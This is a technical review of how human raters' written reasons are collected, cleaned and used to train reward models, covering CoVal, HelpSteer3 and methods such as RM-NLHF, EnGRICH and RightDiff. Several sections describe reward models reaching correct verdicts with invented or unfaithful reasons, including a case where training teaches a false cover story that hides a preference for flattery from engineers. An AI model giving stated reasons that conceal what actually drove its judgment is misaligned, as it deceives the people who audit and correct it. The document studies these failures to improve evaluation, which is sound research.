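CoVal's participants each saw up to 20 requests that OpenAI had generated to raise questions of value, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, they ranked four answers and then rated six supplied criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated.

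Hitzig and colleagues released the results in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per request, even when some conflict. The core version has at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds this much to its score:

contribution = mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

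The team then divides the total by the highest possible score. If two criteria have the same mean rating, one that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that only its author rated. So an unusual but honest criterion that somebody added has less influence than an equally well-rated one from the supplied list.

To test the scores, the team recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. They used 140 of the requests, with three answers to each. The first was the original crowd's favourite. An AI model had rewritten the second to meet more of the criteria and the third to be clearer and more helpful without using the criteria.

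When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The team also combined everyone's rankings into one ranking for each request. The full criteria put 75% of pairs in the same order as the combined ranking, and the core criteria did so for 76%.

These results are compatible because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 70% of people prefer the crowd's favourite in every pair. Scores that pick that favourite 75% of the time will match individual choices 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, and even perfect scores would match only 70%. A little over 60% is therefore a better result than it sounds. However, when two scores were close, they predicted choices only slightly better than chance.

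Hitzig and colleagues write that CoVal "captures why" people prefer an answer. The test supports the weaker claim that the criteria describe qualities people tend to like. The scores predicted the choices of new participants about as well as those of the people who had supplied the criteria and ratings, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a general standard. If the criteria reflected each person's own reasons, they should predict that person's choices better than a stranger's, but the test could not have detected this advantage because the scores pool everyone's ratings.

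The original rankings provide more direct evidence, because the criteria were supposed to explain those choices. The full criteria matched the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs and the core criteria on 58%, with 50% expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the later ones, because the answers were different. They also note that the original answers varied more widely in score. That makes the weaker result harder to explain, because they found that scores predict preferences better when the gap between two answers' scores is larger.

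People may have based much of the original ranking on something other than the criteria. The criteria may also have been the right ones but badly combined, or the scoring may have been wrong about which answers met them. Any of these possibilities is a reason not to treat the criteria as a record of why people ranked the answers as they did.

Rating the criteria after the ranking creates another difficulty. A participant who had put an answer first because it supported their political side could rate "takes a clear stance" highly and believe that was their reason. The supplied list makes this easier because it contains respectable reasons that the participant might never have thought of. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may anchor people's responses or miss their real concerns.

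The team could use its existing data for a better test, by checking for each request whether a participant's own ratings predict that participant's ranking better than another participant's ratings do. If they don't, the ratings contain little information about the individual. Even if they do, the participant might have adjusted the ratings to fit the ranking, so a stronger test would have half the participants rate the criteria before seeing any answers.

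Criteria can be useful without explaining anyone's choice. One core criterion is that a parent talking to a child about being gay should express unconditional love. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a critic who thinks this criterion is inappropriate could remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. The critic would be screening a public standard and wouldn't need to know why any participant ranked one answer above another.

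### What data cleaning removes

Researchers usually clean written reasons before publishing or using them, and the entries they remove may include the ones that screening needs.

Hitzig and colleagues cleaned the CoVal data by using AI models to remove written criteria such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this", which didn't follow the instructions. The models also removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply. The researchers don't report how many criteria this removed, so the usable share is unknown.

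Participants wrote "I like this" in a box for new criteria, just after reading six supplied ones. It would be a candid reason for a ranking, but some participants may have been endorsing a criterion on the list rather than explaining why they liked an answer. Removing such entries makes sense for a list of standards, since nobody can check whether an answer meets "I like this", but less sense for a study of why people ranked answers as they did.

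Wang and colleagues at Alibaba built a benchmark from 1,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3. They had GPT-5 turn the raters' reasons into checklists of separate points, which they use to assess the reasons that AI judges give. GPT-5 had to keep only specific problems in the answers, and it removed vague remarks, neutral statements and points that contradicted one another.

In one example, a user insisted that a minister had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. A rater commented that one answer was better "because it's less subjective", and the model removed the comment as a subjective evaluation. In another example, the model removed "The response is perfectly helpful" for the same reason.

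These rules would exclude "A was lovely about the poem" because it names no problem in either answer. They might allow a complaint that B spent too long on the second verse. The checklist would then make a rater who enjoyed A's flattery look like one who had found a fault in B.

GPT-5 could also use details from the raters' longer evaluations to make a vague remark concrete, so a point on a checklist may be more specific than the summary it came from. It merged comments from several raters too, so a checklist may not match any one person's reasons. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 cases and judged that the points faithfully reflected the originals, but a faithful summary of several raters' comments can still omit the sentence that would have shown that one of them approved for the wrong reasons.

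The team then kept only comparisons with three to seven points, reasoning that very short or very long lists often indicated poor feedback. From a separate set of 350 creative-writing comparisons, it removed every case on which the three raters disagreed, leaving 207. Removing these cases produces a cleaner standard for testing AI judges, and it also excludes many of the cases in which taste, loyalty or answer order could have tipped the decision.

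*R-Align* (2026), another project on reward models, has an AI model extract the "core decisive factors" from a human expert's explanation and tells the model to ignore boilerplate and generic politeness. This assumes that the explanation includes the decisive factor and that this factor isn't one of the generic remarks.

HelpSteer2-Preference dropped the 7.6% of written reasons that never stated which answer was better, because the team wanted every reason in the same format. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the answers. Others said the two answers were equally good, although the form did not allow a tie.

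A rater who writes that two answers are equally good admits that the choice was nearly arbitrary, like the shoppers' choice of stockings. The team excluded the unusable reasons but kept the preferences. The remaining 92.4% of reasons were usable in that they had the right format, but that figure doesn't measure how many were true.

A rater who gives a vague reason may still have judged well, as when a tired rater writes "A is just better" about an answer that is better. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 approvals have bad grounds, and that 100 of the 1,000 come with generic reasons. If 40 of those 100 have bad grounds, discarding all 100 leaves 160 bad approvals among 900, which lowers the share from 20% to 17.8%. That improvement is small, but a company that deletes the generic reasons and keeps the approvals gets no improvement and can't find out later whether discarding them would have helped.

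A company could keep the deleted entries in a separate file, each linked to its rater and label. Experts could then check labels that had generic reasons and labels that had specific ones, without seeing the reasons. If both groups had the same error rate, the cleaning would have removed nothing useful for finding wrong labels.

### Writing reasons for a living

Raters who write hundreds of reasons learn what the project accepts. In one of the sample reasons in Nvidia's guidelines, a rater prefers an answer because of its "style and formatting" and adds that it gives more facts. A rater could write the same two remarks for a large share of comparisons.

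How often raters cite a particular reason depends partly on how much space they have and on what the instructions bring to mind. Reasons averaged 483 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference and 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference, which asked for only one or two sentences. A different company managed the raters for answers in languages other than English, and their reasons averaged 144 characters. In the code subset, where raters had to judge whether programs had enough comments, reasons mentioned length more often than in the general subset.

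Projects have long tried to block boilerplate with automatic checks. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of collections of explanations, describes a collection whose software required at least four words and rejected text that only copied the question or an answer. The collection's creators then removed explanations that followed a template. Such checks catch explanations written with the least effort, but a rater can pass them by using a slightly longer template.

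Even conscientious raters have habits that recur whatever they are judging. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had judged the same pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and had explained each judgment. The researchers then trained a program to identify which of the four had written an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

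Explanations of the same pair tend to be similar because they discuss the same sentences. The researchers therefore converted each judgment and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted the part that reflected the sentences being judged. The program identified the writer 57.3% of the time from a single entry and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 entries by the same person.

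Some of the differences were in style. One person wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" and words like "might" more than the others. But the lists of numbers also included each person's verdict, and the four people differed in how often they gave each verdict. The 96.4% therefore measures how recognisable people's judgments and explanations are together, not just their writing style.

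A rater who always objects to missing information may really care about it, so a repeated reason isn't necessarily false. But a reader who flags vague or hesitant reasons may mostly be flagging the raters who usually write that way. If a careful rater often writes "might" and a careless one writes confidently, screening could remove the better labels. A company could reduce this problem by checking whether each reason differs from the same rater's usual ones.

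Such departures might also reveal that somebody else, or an AI model, has started writing the reasons. Both parts of HelpSteer3 allowed raters to search the internet but prohibited AI tools. The ban shows that the project saw a risk, but not how many raters broke the rule. Rates of AI use in other kinds of online work wouldn't settle that question for professional raters.

A rater can easily choose A, paste both answers into a chatbot and ask for two sentences in favour of A. The result will probably be specific, impersonal and grammatical, as requested in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines. The HelpSteer3 critiques had to be in English even when the answer was in another language, which gave raters less comfortable writing in English another reason to seek help.

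Using AI to correct grammar is much less harmful than using it to find a reason. If a rater writes "A more nice with my poem" and has a chatbot change this to "A is kinder about the poem", the comment still gives the rater's own reason. But when a rater asks the chatbot why A is better, the chatbot could pick any of A's merits, and its answer doesn't show why the rater preferred A.

AI-written reasons would weaken screening even if most raters wrote their own. In the earlier example, raters' own words exposed 30% of the bad approvals, and screening cut the bad share from 20% to 15.6%. If raters had AI write the reasons for a third of the bad approvals, and none of those reasons exposed the problem, only 20% of the bad approvals would be exposed and screening would cut the bad share only to 17.4%. The one-third figure is an assumption, which a company could replace by measuring AI use among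 its raters.

Chatbot-written reasons are hard to detect. A form can block pasting and record how long a rater spends typing, but a rater can retype a chatbot's sentences. Comparing new entries with a rater's earlier ones works only if the rater wrote the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues have also trained small AI models to imitate particular people's judgments and explanations, and found that training on a person's past entries worked better than giving a model examples or a profile. They want to produce more such data at scale, but the same method could produce reasons in a rater's usual style for comparisons the rater never read.

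A company might do better to reduce the incentive by accepting reasons in any language, tolerating mistakes and fragments, and letting raters write "I couldn't tell them apart" without losing work. Those entries would be harder to process automatically, and some would break every rule in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, but they would be more likely to contain what the rater actually thought.

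## Reward models trained on written reasons and critiques

Besides screening rationales, developers can train models on them. When they do, they usually keep every label with its reason, hoping that a model that learns why one answer won will judge new answers better.

### Adding a reason to the training objective

The method that Just and colleagues published in 2024 trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. If A is the answer that won, B the answer that lost and r the rationale, the penalty for one comparison is

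−log σ(s(A) − s(B)) − γ log π(r | request, A beat B)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. The score s(A) is β log(π(A)/π₀(A)), where β is a constant, π(A) is the probability the chatbot now gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability it gave A before this training. The score is high when training has made A more likely. The second term uses the probability that the chatbot would write the rationale r if someone showed it both answers, told it that A had won and asked why. The number γ sets how much the rationale counts, and if it is zero, only the label matters.

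The chatbot therefore learns to explain a verdict it already has. In most experiments, the small language model that the team was about to train also wrote the rationales.

Just and colleagues give a theoretical argument that rationales make learning more efficient. They first measure how much a rationale reveals about the preference beyond the request and the answers. If a comparison looks like a toss-up from the answers alone, a rationale that always supports the recorded winner provides one bit of information, one that supports it 80% of the time provides about 0.28 bits, and one that supports it half the time provides none.

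They then derive a limit on how much worse a model does on new comparisons than on the n comparisons it trained on:

gap ≤ √(c(P + X)/n)

Here c is a constant, P is what the trained model has learned about the recorded preferences, and X is whatever else it has learned. Without rationales, X includes irrelevant details of the requests and answers, but X is small if the model relies on rationales that contain little that is irrelevant to the preference. Halving P + X would give the same limit with half as many comparisons.

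The argument compares upper limits, so it doesn't prove that rationales help in any particular case. It also measures irrelevance by how much information a rationale contains beyond which answer won. By that measure, "A is better" is ideal, even though it adds nothing to the label. Whether the rationale is true doesn't affect the measure either, because "A is more accurate" reveals the label just as well when the rater actually chose A for its flattery.

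The experiments are more persuasive. Rationales cut the data needed by up to two-thirds. On one dataset, the chatbot trained with rationales also gave answers less than a fifth as long as those from a chatbot trained the ordinary way, and it was slightly more accurate on trivia questions. The experiments used GPT-4o to judge which chatbot's answers were better, so the saving in data depends on one model's preferences. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on rationales sometimes made language models perform worse, depending on how difficult the task was.

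### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Developers commonly train a generative reward model by having it write several assessments of the same comparison, each ending in a verdict, and then reinforcing those whose verdict matches the rater's label. Rewarding correct final answers works well in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. But a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model that understood neither response would still match the label half the time, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning it had written in those cases.

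*R-Align* gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is about the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer's bulleted list is easier to scan. Reinforcing that assessment could teach the reward model to favour lists.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared reward models' critiques with those that raters had written for HelpSteer3. They summarise the result as 20–30% of correct verdicts coming with flawed critiques, though some models did worse. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small specialised model.

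"Flawed" here means too unlike the human critique, so a model could count as flawed for finding a real fault that the raters had missed. The team tested the measure on 49 critiques that it had marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 45 of them correctly when it compared their main points with the human critique, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini judged 42 correctly. Without the human critique, they judged only 36 and 24 correctly. Human critiques apparently contain information that an AI judge can miss, but 49 cases is a small sample.

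Their training method, RM-NLHF, uses this rule:

| Assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, critique unlike the human one | 1 |
| Right verdict, critique like the human one | 1 + λ |

The number λ sets the size of the bonus and lies between 0 and 1. GPT-5 mini measures the similarity by combining the share of the human's main points that the model made with the share of the model's main points that the human made. The model gets the bonus if the combined score is above 0.5. The model gets no credit for a good critique with a wrong verdict, and accuracy fell when the researchers tried giving such credit.

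Most preference datasets have labels but no critiques. For those, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward. It reads the request, both answers and the reward model's critique, and produces a number between 0 and 1 + λ. It learns to match the rewards from comparisons that have human critiques. On a label-only comparison, a wrong verdict still scores 0, while a right one scores 1 plus any part of MetaRM's prediction above 1. The researchers keep retraining MetaRM as the reward model's critiques change, because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate.

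This worked better than giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, which did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller reward model averaged 61.6% without any reward for critiques and 63.4% with it, a modest improvement. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven listed scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in October in *EnGRICH*. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. Their helper model lists the key points that a good critique should make, rather than predicting one number, and another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique scores 2m/(2m + u + 2e). A critique that matches two points and omits two scores 0.67. If it gets one of those last two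 points wrong instead of omitting it, it scores 0.57. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over RM-NLHF on seven benchmarks.

The reasons a reward model gives may also affect the chatbot it trains. *R-Align* compares two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match the reference for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. When each model was used to train a chatbot, both chatbots' rewards kept rising, but on independent tests Qwen3-14B's chatbot improved and RRM-32B's got much worse.

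One pair of models can't show that the reasons made the difference, since the models differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons, combining several raters' comments for HelpSteer3 and explaining the known label for the other two benchmarks. It then judged whether other models' reasons matched these references, so it is unsurprising that its own reasons had by far the lowest mismatch rate, between 1.6% and 5.6%.

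### Matching reasons one by one

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team proposed rationale consistency, a stricter measure than a rough comparison of two critiques, which can miss a lot. GPT-5 first removed vague and subjective remarks from the human reasons in HelpSteer3 and turned the rest into checklists. The reward model being tested lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another model scores each checklist item against each of the five reasons, from 0 (no real match) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence).

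Each reason can match only one human point. Otherwise a model could write "B has many errors" and get credit for finding all of them. The evaluator chooses the pairing with the highest total score, S. If the human checklist has H points, then across N comparisons

rationale consistency = (1/N) × the sum of S/H

In one comparison, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, telling people to play their game in advance to relieve stress. The checklist had four points: answer A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred B. The written reasons from o3 covered three of the four points and scored 75%. Those from o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading that promised ads under 100 characters, without checking the ads' length, and scored zero.

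That contrast held more generally among 19 models. For example, o3-mini had similar outcome accuracy to o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Replacing the model that did the matching barely changed the scores, so the measure seems repeatable.

The 0.4 figure is harder to interpret because a checklist can combine points from several raters, and two careful people may notice different faults in the same answer. We would need to know how well one rater's reasons match another's to judge how far 0.4 falls short. A reward model could also score poorly by listing five true faults that no rater mentioned.

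The Qwen team calls a right verdict with mismatched reasons "deceptive alignment". Safety researchers normally use that term for a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. But a reward model that has learned to associate emojis with winning can choose the right answer for a bad reason without trying to deceive anyone.

To train a reward model, the team multiplies two rewards:

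final reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the rater's and 0 otherwise. The rationale reward depends on how many of the human points in the checklist the model matches and how early it lists them. Suppose the checklist has four points and the model gives four reasons, two of which match. The reward is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5 if the matches come first and (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.21, if they come last.

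Multiplying is harsher than adding a bonus. For example, eight assessments of one comparison might include two with the right verdict and sound reasons, three with the right verdict and poor reasons, and three with the wrong verdict. Training makes assessments that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The table shows how far each kind of assessment scores from the average, with λ set to 1 and reasons scored as either 1 or 0.

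| Assessment | Verdict only | Bonus for reasons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | +0.375 | +1.125 | +0.75 |
| Right verdict, poor reasons | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.625 | −0.875 | −0.25 |

Only the product weakens right verdicts with poor reasons, but it treats them exactly like wrong verdicts.

Training with the product raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which other people had annotated, the product raised it only from 23.9% to 25.3%. So most of what the model learned about matching human reasons was specific to the kind of data it had trained on. But the reward models did get better at choosing answers. The larger one averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after verdict-only training. A chatbot trained with this reward model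 scored 69.1% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one whose reward model had learned from verdicts alone.

The reasons also became more specific with the product. Verdict-only training raised the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, while training with the product lowered it to 0.05%. The checklists would produce part of this drop, because GPT-5 had kept only points about problems, so praise could never match them and earned no reward. If raters were often choosing answers for pleasant qualities, this reward model would learn not to mention those qualities.

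When the Qwen team rewarded only a reward model's reasons, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Matching human reasons therefore doesn't show that a reward model based its verdict on them.

### Checking the steps before the verdict

Two papers from November 2026 extend supervision to more of the assessment. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the reward model write criteria for comparing the answers, decide which answer is better on each criterion (or call a tie), and then choose a winner. If training rewards only the final choice, the model can pick a winner first and then judge it better on every criterion.

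STEP-GRM adds two kinds of supervision. The first comes from a separate model that is given the two answers and a single criterion, and picks the better answer on that criterion. It isn't given the other criteria or the final verdict, so it can't simply favor the overall winner. The reward model gets a higher reward when its judgments on the criteria match this checker's. The second comes from reference criteria written by a larger AI model. During training, the reward model recomputes the probability of its own assessment with those criteria added to its input, and the method reinforces the parts that become more probable.

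The researchers tested the result against human reasons from HelpSteer3.

| Training | Outcome accuracy | Agreement with human reasons | Accuracy on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Verdicts only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Verdicts and criterion checks | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Verdicts and reference criteria | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
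| All three | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model better at predicting the winner but worse at giving the raters' reasons. Checking each criterion made individual decisions much more accurate but recovered only about half of the lost agreement with human reasons. Guidance from the reference criteria raised that agreement above its original level, and combining the two methods worked best. A model learns from the reference which criteria to choose, and checking helps it judge them.

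The reference criteria did not come from raters, yet they brought the reward model closer to the raters' reasons. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, a model can learn to predict many of the reasons people give without information about what influenced those people. A model's agreement with human reasons is therefore weak evidence that it has access to what influenced a particular rater.

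The other paper, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adds an earlier step. The reward model first lists the differences between the two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, judges both answers by them and picks a winner. For the training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the request and the list of differences, without seeing the full answers. This made it harder for the larger model to invent criteria that suited an answer it already preferred.

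During reinforcement learning, RightDiff multiplies the outcome reward by a score for how well the model's claims match the reference evidence. As in the Qwen team's method, each claim can match only one item. If the reference has n items, RightDiff counts only the model's first n claims. Without that limit, the average number of differences the model listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1, since extra guesses could only help its score.

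The researchers measured how much of the reference evidence the model found on HelpSteer3 comparisons where raters agreed. It found 68.3% before reinforcement learning, 54.1% after verdict-only training and 79.6% with the full method. Outcome accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1% with verdict-only training and to 77.7% with the full method. Chen and colleagues describe the reference as human consensus evidence, but a Qwen model wrote it while reconstructing the raters' comments. These scores aren't comparable with those for STEP-GRM, which used a different reference.

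Three experiments have found that training a reward model only on verdicts can improve its choices while making its reasons less like the reference. The finding looks solid for models of this kind, but the experiments aren't independent. All three use HelpSteer3 and Qwen models, and the two November papers share a lead author and much of their training data.

RightDiff also specifies which reasons count as good. Its instructions treat factual accuracy, valid reasoning and following the request as material, and length and decoration as immaterial unless the user asked for them. This could help prevent a reward model from favouring padded answers. It is less suitable when raters are meant to provide evidence of what a community likes, since people may legitimately prefer an answer for its style.

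### When the reference is a cover story

Methods that reward a model for matching human reasons treat those reasons as correct. Suppose the rater from the earlier poetry example picks the flattering answer A and writes, "A is more accurate. B is wrong about the second verse." In fact, B is right that the verse doesn't scan. The table shows the reward for three possible assessments, again with λ at 1 and reasons scored as 1 or 0.

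| What the reward model writes | Verdict | Verdict only | Bonus for reasons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B correctly says that the second verse does not scan" | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A praises the poem" | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "B is wrong about the second verse" | A | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Training on the label alone already teaches the reward model to prefer flattery here, and training on the rationale as well teaches it to give a false explanation. Under the product rule, an assessment that picks A and cites the flattery as the reason earns no more than one that picks B. An engineer who later reads the reward model's assessments to see whether it favours flattery would find the rater's false reason instead.

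The Qwen team's cleaning could well keep the complaint about B because it is specific and describes a problem. GPT-5 was instructed not to evaluate the answers itself, so if no other rater contradicted the complaint, nothing in the procedure would show that it was false.

EnGRICH could make such an error harder to correct. When every assessment in a group disagrees with the label, the method shows the reward model which key points one assessment missed or got wrong, has it try again, and keeps the new assessment if its verdict matches the label. The prompt doesn't reveal the label, but if the label is wrong, this step pushes the reward model away from a correct judgment.

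AI-written reasons don't solve the problem if the AI starts from the rater's choice. *R-Align* has Gemini 3 Pro explain whichever answer the label names, and Wu's experiments showed that some AI judges will defend even a choice they never made. RightDiff does better because its larger model judges each comparison without seeing the label, and the example is discarded if the model's choice differs from the label. In the poetry case, a competent model would pick B, so the bad label would be discarded without anyone reading the rater's reason. But the same rule also discards good labels when the model is mistaken, and honest preferences that the model doesn't share.

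### Reasons that are true whatever moved the rater

The objection is much weaker when a reason points to something anyone can check. In the ad example, A's first ad has about 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them. "A exceeds the limit" is true if hashtags count, even if the rater disliked A for some other reason and went looking for a fault.

A true reason can be better training material than an honest account of why the rater chose an answer. The boiling point of ethanol did not influence the earlier rater's choice, but a reward model that learns to check boiling points will judge correctly when the next flattering answer gets one wrong. If the rater had written "A praised my question", the company could have discarded the label, but the reward model would have learned nothing about ethanol.

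RM-NLHF provides some evidence that training a reward model on human critiques makes its own critiques more useful. The researchers had reward models criticise answers, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise the answers using only those critiques. On HumanEval+, which tests computer programs by running them, 87.2% of the revised programs passed with critiques from RM-NLHF, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a model trained on verdicts alone. On a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. A critique can't make a program pass its tests just by sounding persuasive, so the human critiques had taught the reward model something about real faults.

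This reply works best for code, arithmetic and explicit instructions. A reason like "A is warmer" can't be checked in the same way, and flattery is hardest to separate from merit in matters of tone. A set of true reasons can also mislead if the rater's standards shift to suit the winner, as participants' standards did in the police chief experiment. A reward model trained on such reasons would learn the same shifting standards.

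A developer could judge reasons by whether they are true and support the verdict, without asking whether they match the rater's. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) describes such a method, called DeCert, which needs no reference explanation. When several assessments reach the same correct verdict, DeCert checks whether each rationale is valid and consistent with that verdict, then trains the reward model to prefer the better-justified ones. The reward model therefore doesn't learn to copy a stated reason that hides the rater's real one. The method still depends on knowing the correct verdict, so if the verdict comes from a rater who was swayed by flattery, it trains the reward model to prefer the best-argued rationales for a wrong verdict.

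### A control that uses known grounds

A model may perform better after training on rationales because they reveal why raters chose as they did, because they are good arguments for the labels, or only because producing extra text makes training more stable. Controls can separate these explanations.

Two experiments by Just and colleagues show that the content of the rationales matters. In one, they shuffled the rationales so that each was attached to a different comparison. The resulting chatbot won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the original rationales, which won 99%. In the other, they reversed the meaning of the rationales, and that chatbot won 10% to the original's 87%. An earlier study outside reward modelling, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), similarly found that a model trained on shuffled explanations was more easily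 misled by superficial cues than one trained on matching explanations.

Shuffled and reversed rationales, though, are both bad arguments and false accounts of the choice, so these controls can't show which defect caused the harm. The control also has to include rationales that are good arguments but false accounts, such as the cover story "the boiling point is correct".

To run this experiment, researchers would need labels with known grounds, which they could create with a simple rule, such as always choosing the answer that praises the user more. They would then write three sets of rationales for those labels. The first would state the real ground, "it praises the user". The second would give a true and relevant merit of the chosen answer, and the third would make specific but false claims about its accuracy. The researchers would train three identical reward models on the labels, each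 with a different set of rationales, and a fourth on the labels alone. They would test all four on new pairs in which the flattering answer was the worse one.

It would support the view that checkable reasons help, regardless of what moved the rater, if the models trained on true merits resisted flattery better than the model trained on labels alone. If false claims made the reward model favour flattery more, or made that preference harder to detect, the result would support the objection. Researchers should also read the assessments to see which models mention the praise. None of the studies described here ran this test.

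Researchers could run a cheaper test on existing data by having an AI model write a reason for each label in the HelpSteer3 comparisons without seeing the rater's comments. They would clean these reasons the same way as the human ones, train one reward model on each set, and compare the two models on new answers. If the models did equally well, the human reasons would have added little that the AI couldn't supply. If the model trained on human reasons did better, the raters would have added something of their own, perhaps by noticing a fault that the AI missed. Even then, a rater could have noticed the fault after choosing the answer for another reason.

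## Tests that change the response or fix the criteria in advance

A company that doubts a written reason can test it instead of judging how convincing it sounds. It can edit an answer and see whether the rater's choice changes, or have raters commit to their criteria before seeing any answers. It can also record what raters read, or ask a second person to check the reason.

### Editing the answer

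In the earlier example, a rater picked the ethanol answer with the right boiling point and some praise (A) over the one with a wrong figure and no praise (B), and gave the boiling point as the reason.

Deleting the praise from A would be a weak test, because a rater who had chosen A for the praise would then have no reason to prefer either answer and might pick A again by chance. Moving the praise to B is a better test, because A then has the correct figures and B has the praise. Another option is to leave the praise in A and swap the figures, so that B is correct.

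| Choice after the praise moves to B | Choice after the figures swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Accuracy mattered more than praise |
| B | A | Praise mattered more than accuracy |
| A | A | Something else about A, such as its style, outweighed the difference between accuracy and praise |
| B | B | The rater otherwise liked B better, and A had won only because it had both advantages |

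Let a be the value the rater puts on the right figure, p the value of the praise, and o the value of everything else that favours A. The gap between A's score and B's is a + p + o originally, a − p + o with the praise moved, and −a + p + o with the figures swapped. A rater who picks A when the praise is moved and B when the figures are swapped must value the right figure more than the praise, by more than the size of o. But p doesn't have to be zero, so praise may still have had some influence.

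The original rater is a poor subject for this test because they learned the figure when they looked it up to write their reason. Writing the reason may also have changed their preference, since people in the card trick often went on to choose a face they had defended by mistake. Showing each rater only one version, chosen at random, is safer, although the result then describes a group rather than any one rater. If 70 of 100 raters choose A when A contains the praise, but only 50 of another 100 choose A when B contains it, the praise probably decided at least 20 or so of the 70 choices. If only 5 of those 70 raters mention the praise, at most about a quarter of the raters it swayed have admitted it, a disclosure rate that can't be calculated from ordinary rating data.

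The company also needs a control, because any edit can disturb a judgment. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used one in a test of language models. The models read short profiles of several candidates, chose one in answer to a question, and named something missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film, saying its profile didn't mention the director's death, but chose it once that fact was added. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

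The results were mixed. In one group of three models, when only one of the two sentences drew the model to the edited candidate, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. A second group of models showed no clear difference, and neither did the first group when it had six candidates instead of four. The clearest finding was that irrelevant sentences changed the choice more often when Rastogi added them to the candidate the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. Without testing irrelevant sentences, Rastogi could have mistaken this effect for evidence that the stated reasons were real.

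*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of AI behaviour, sets a high threshold for claims that an edit matters. It counts such a claim as true only if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were hypotheses that the investigator had found promising enough to test, so a plausible explanation could evidently still be wrong.

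### What edited pairs have found

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models and people judge pairs of edited answers. The edits varied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase it, then rewrote those versions to reduce it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of AI rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

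The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, so a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a fault.

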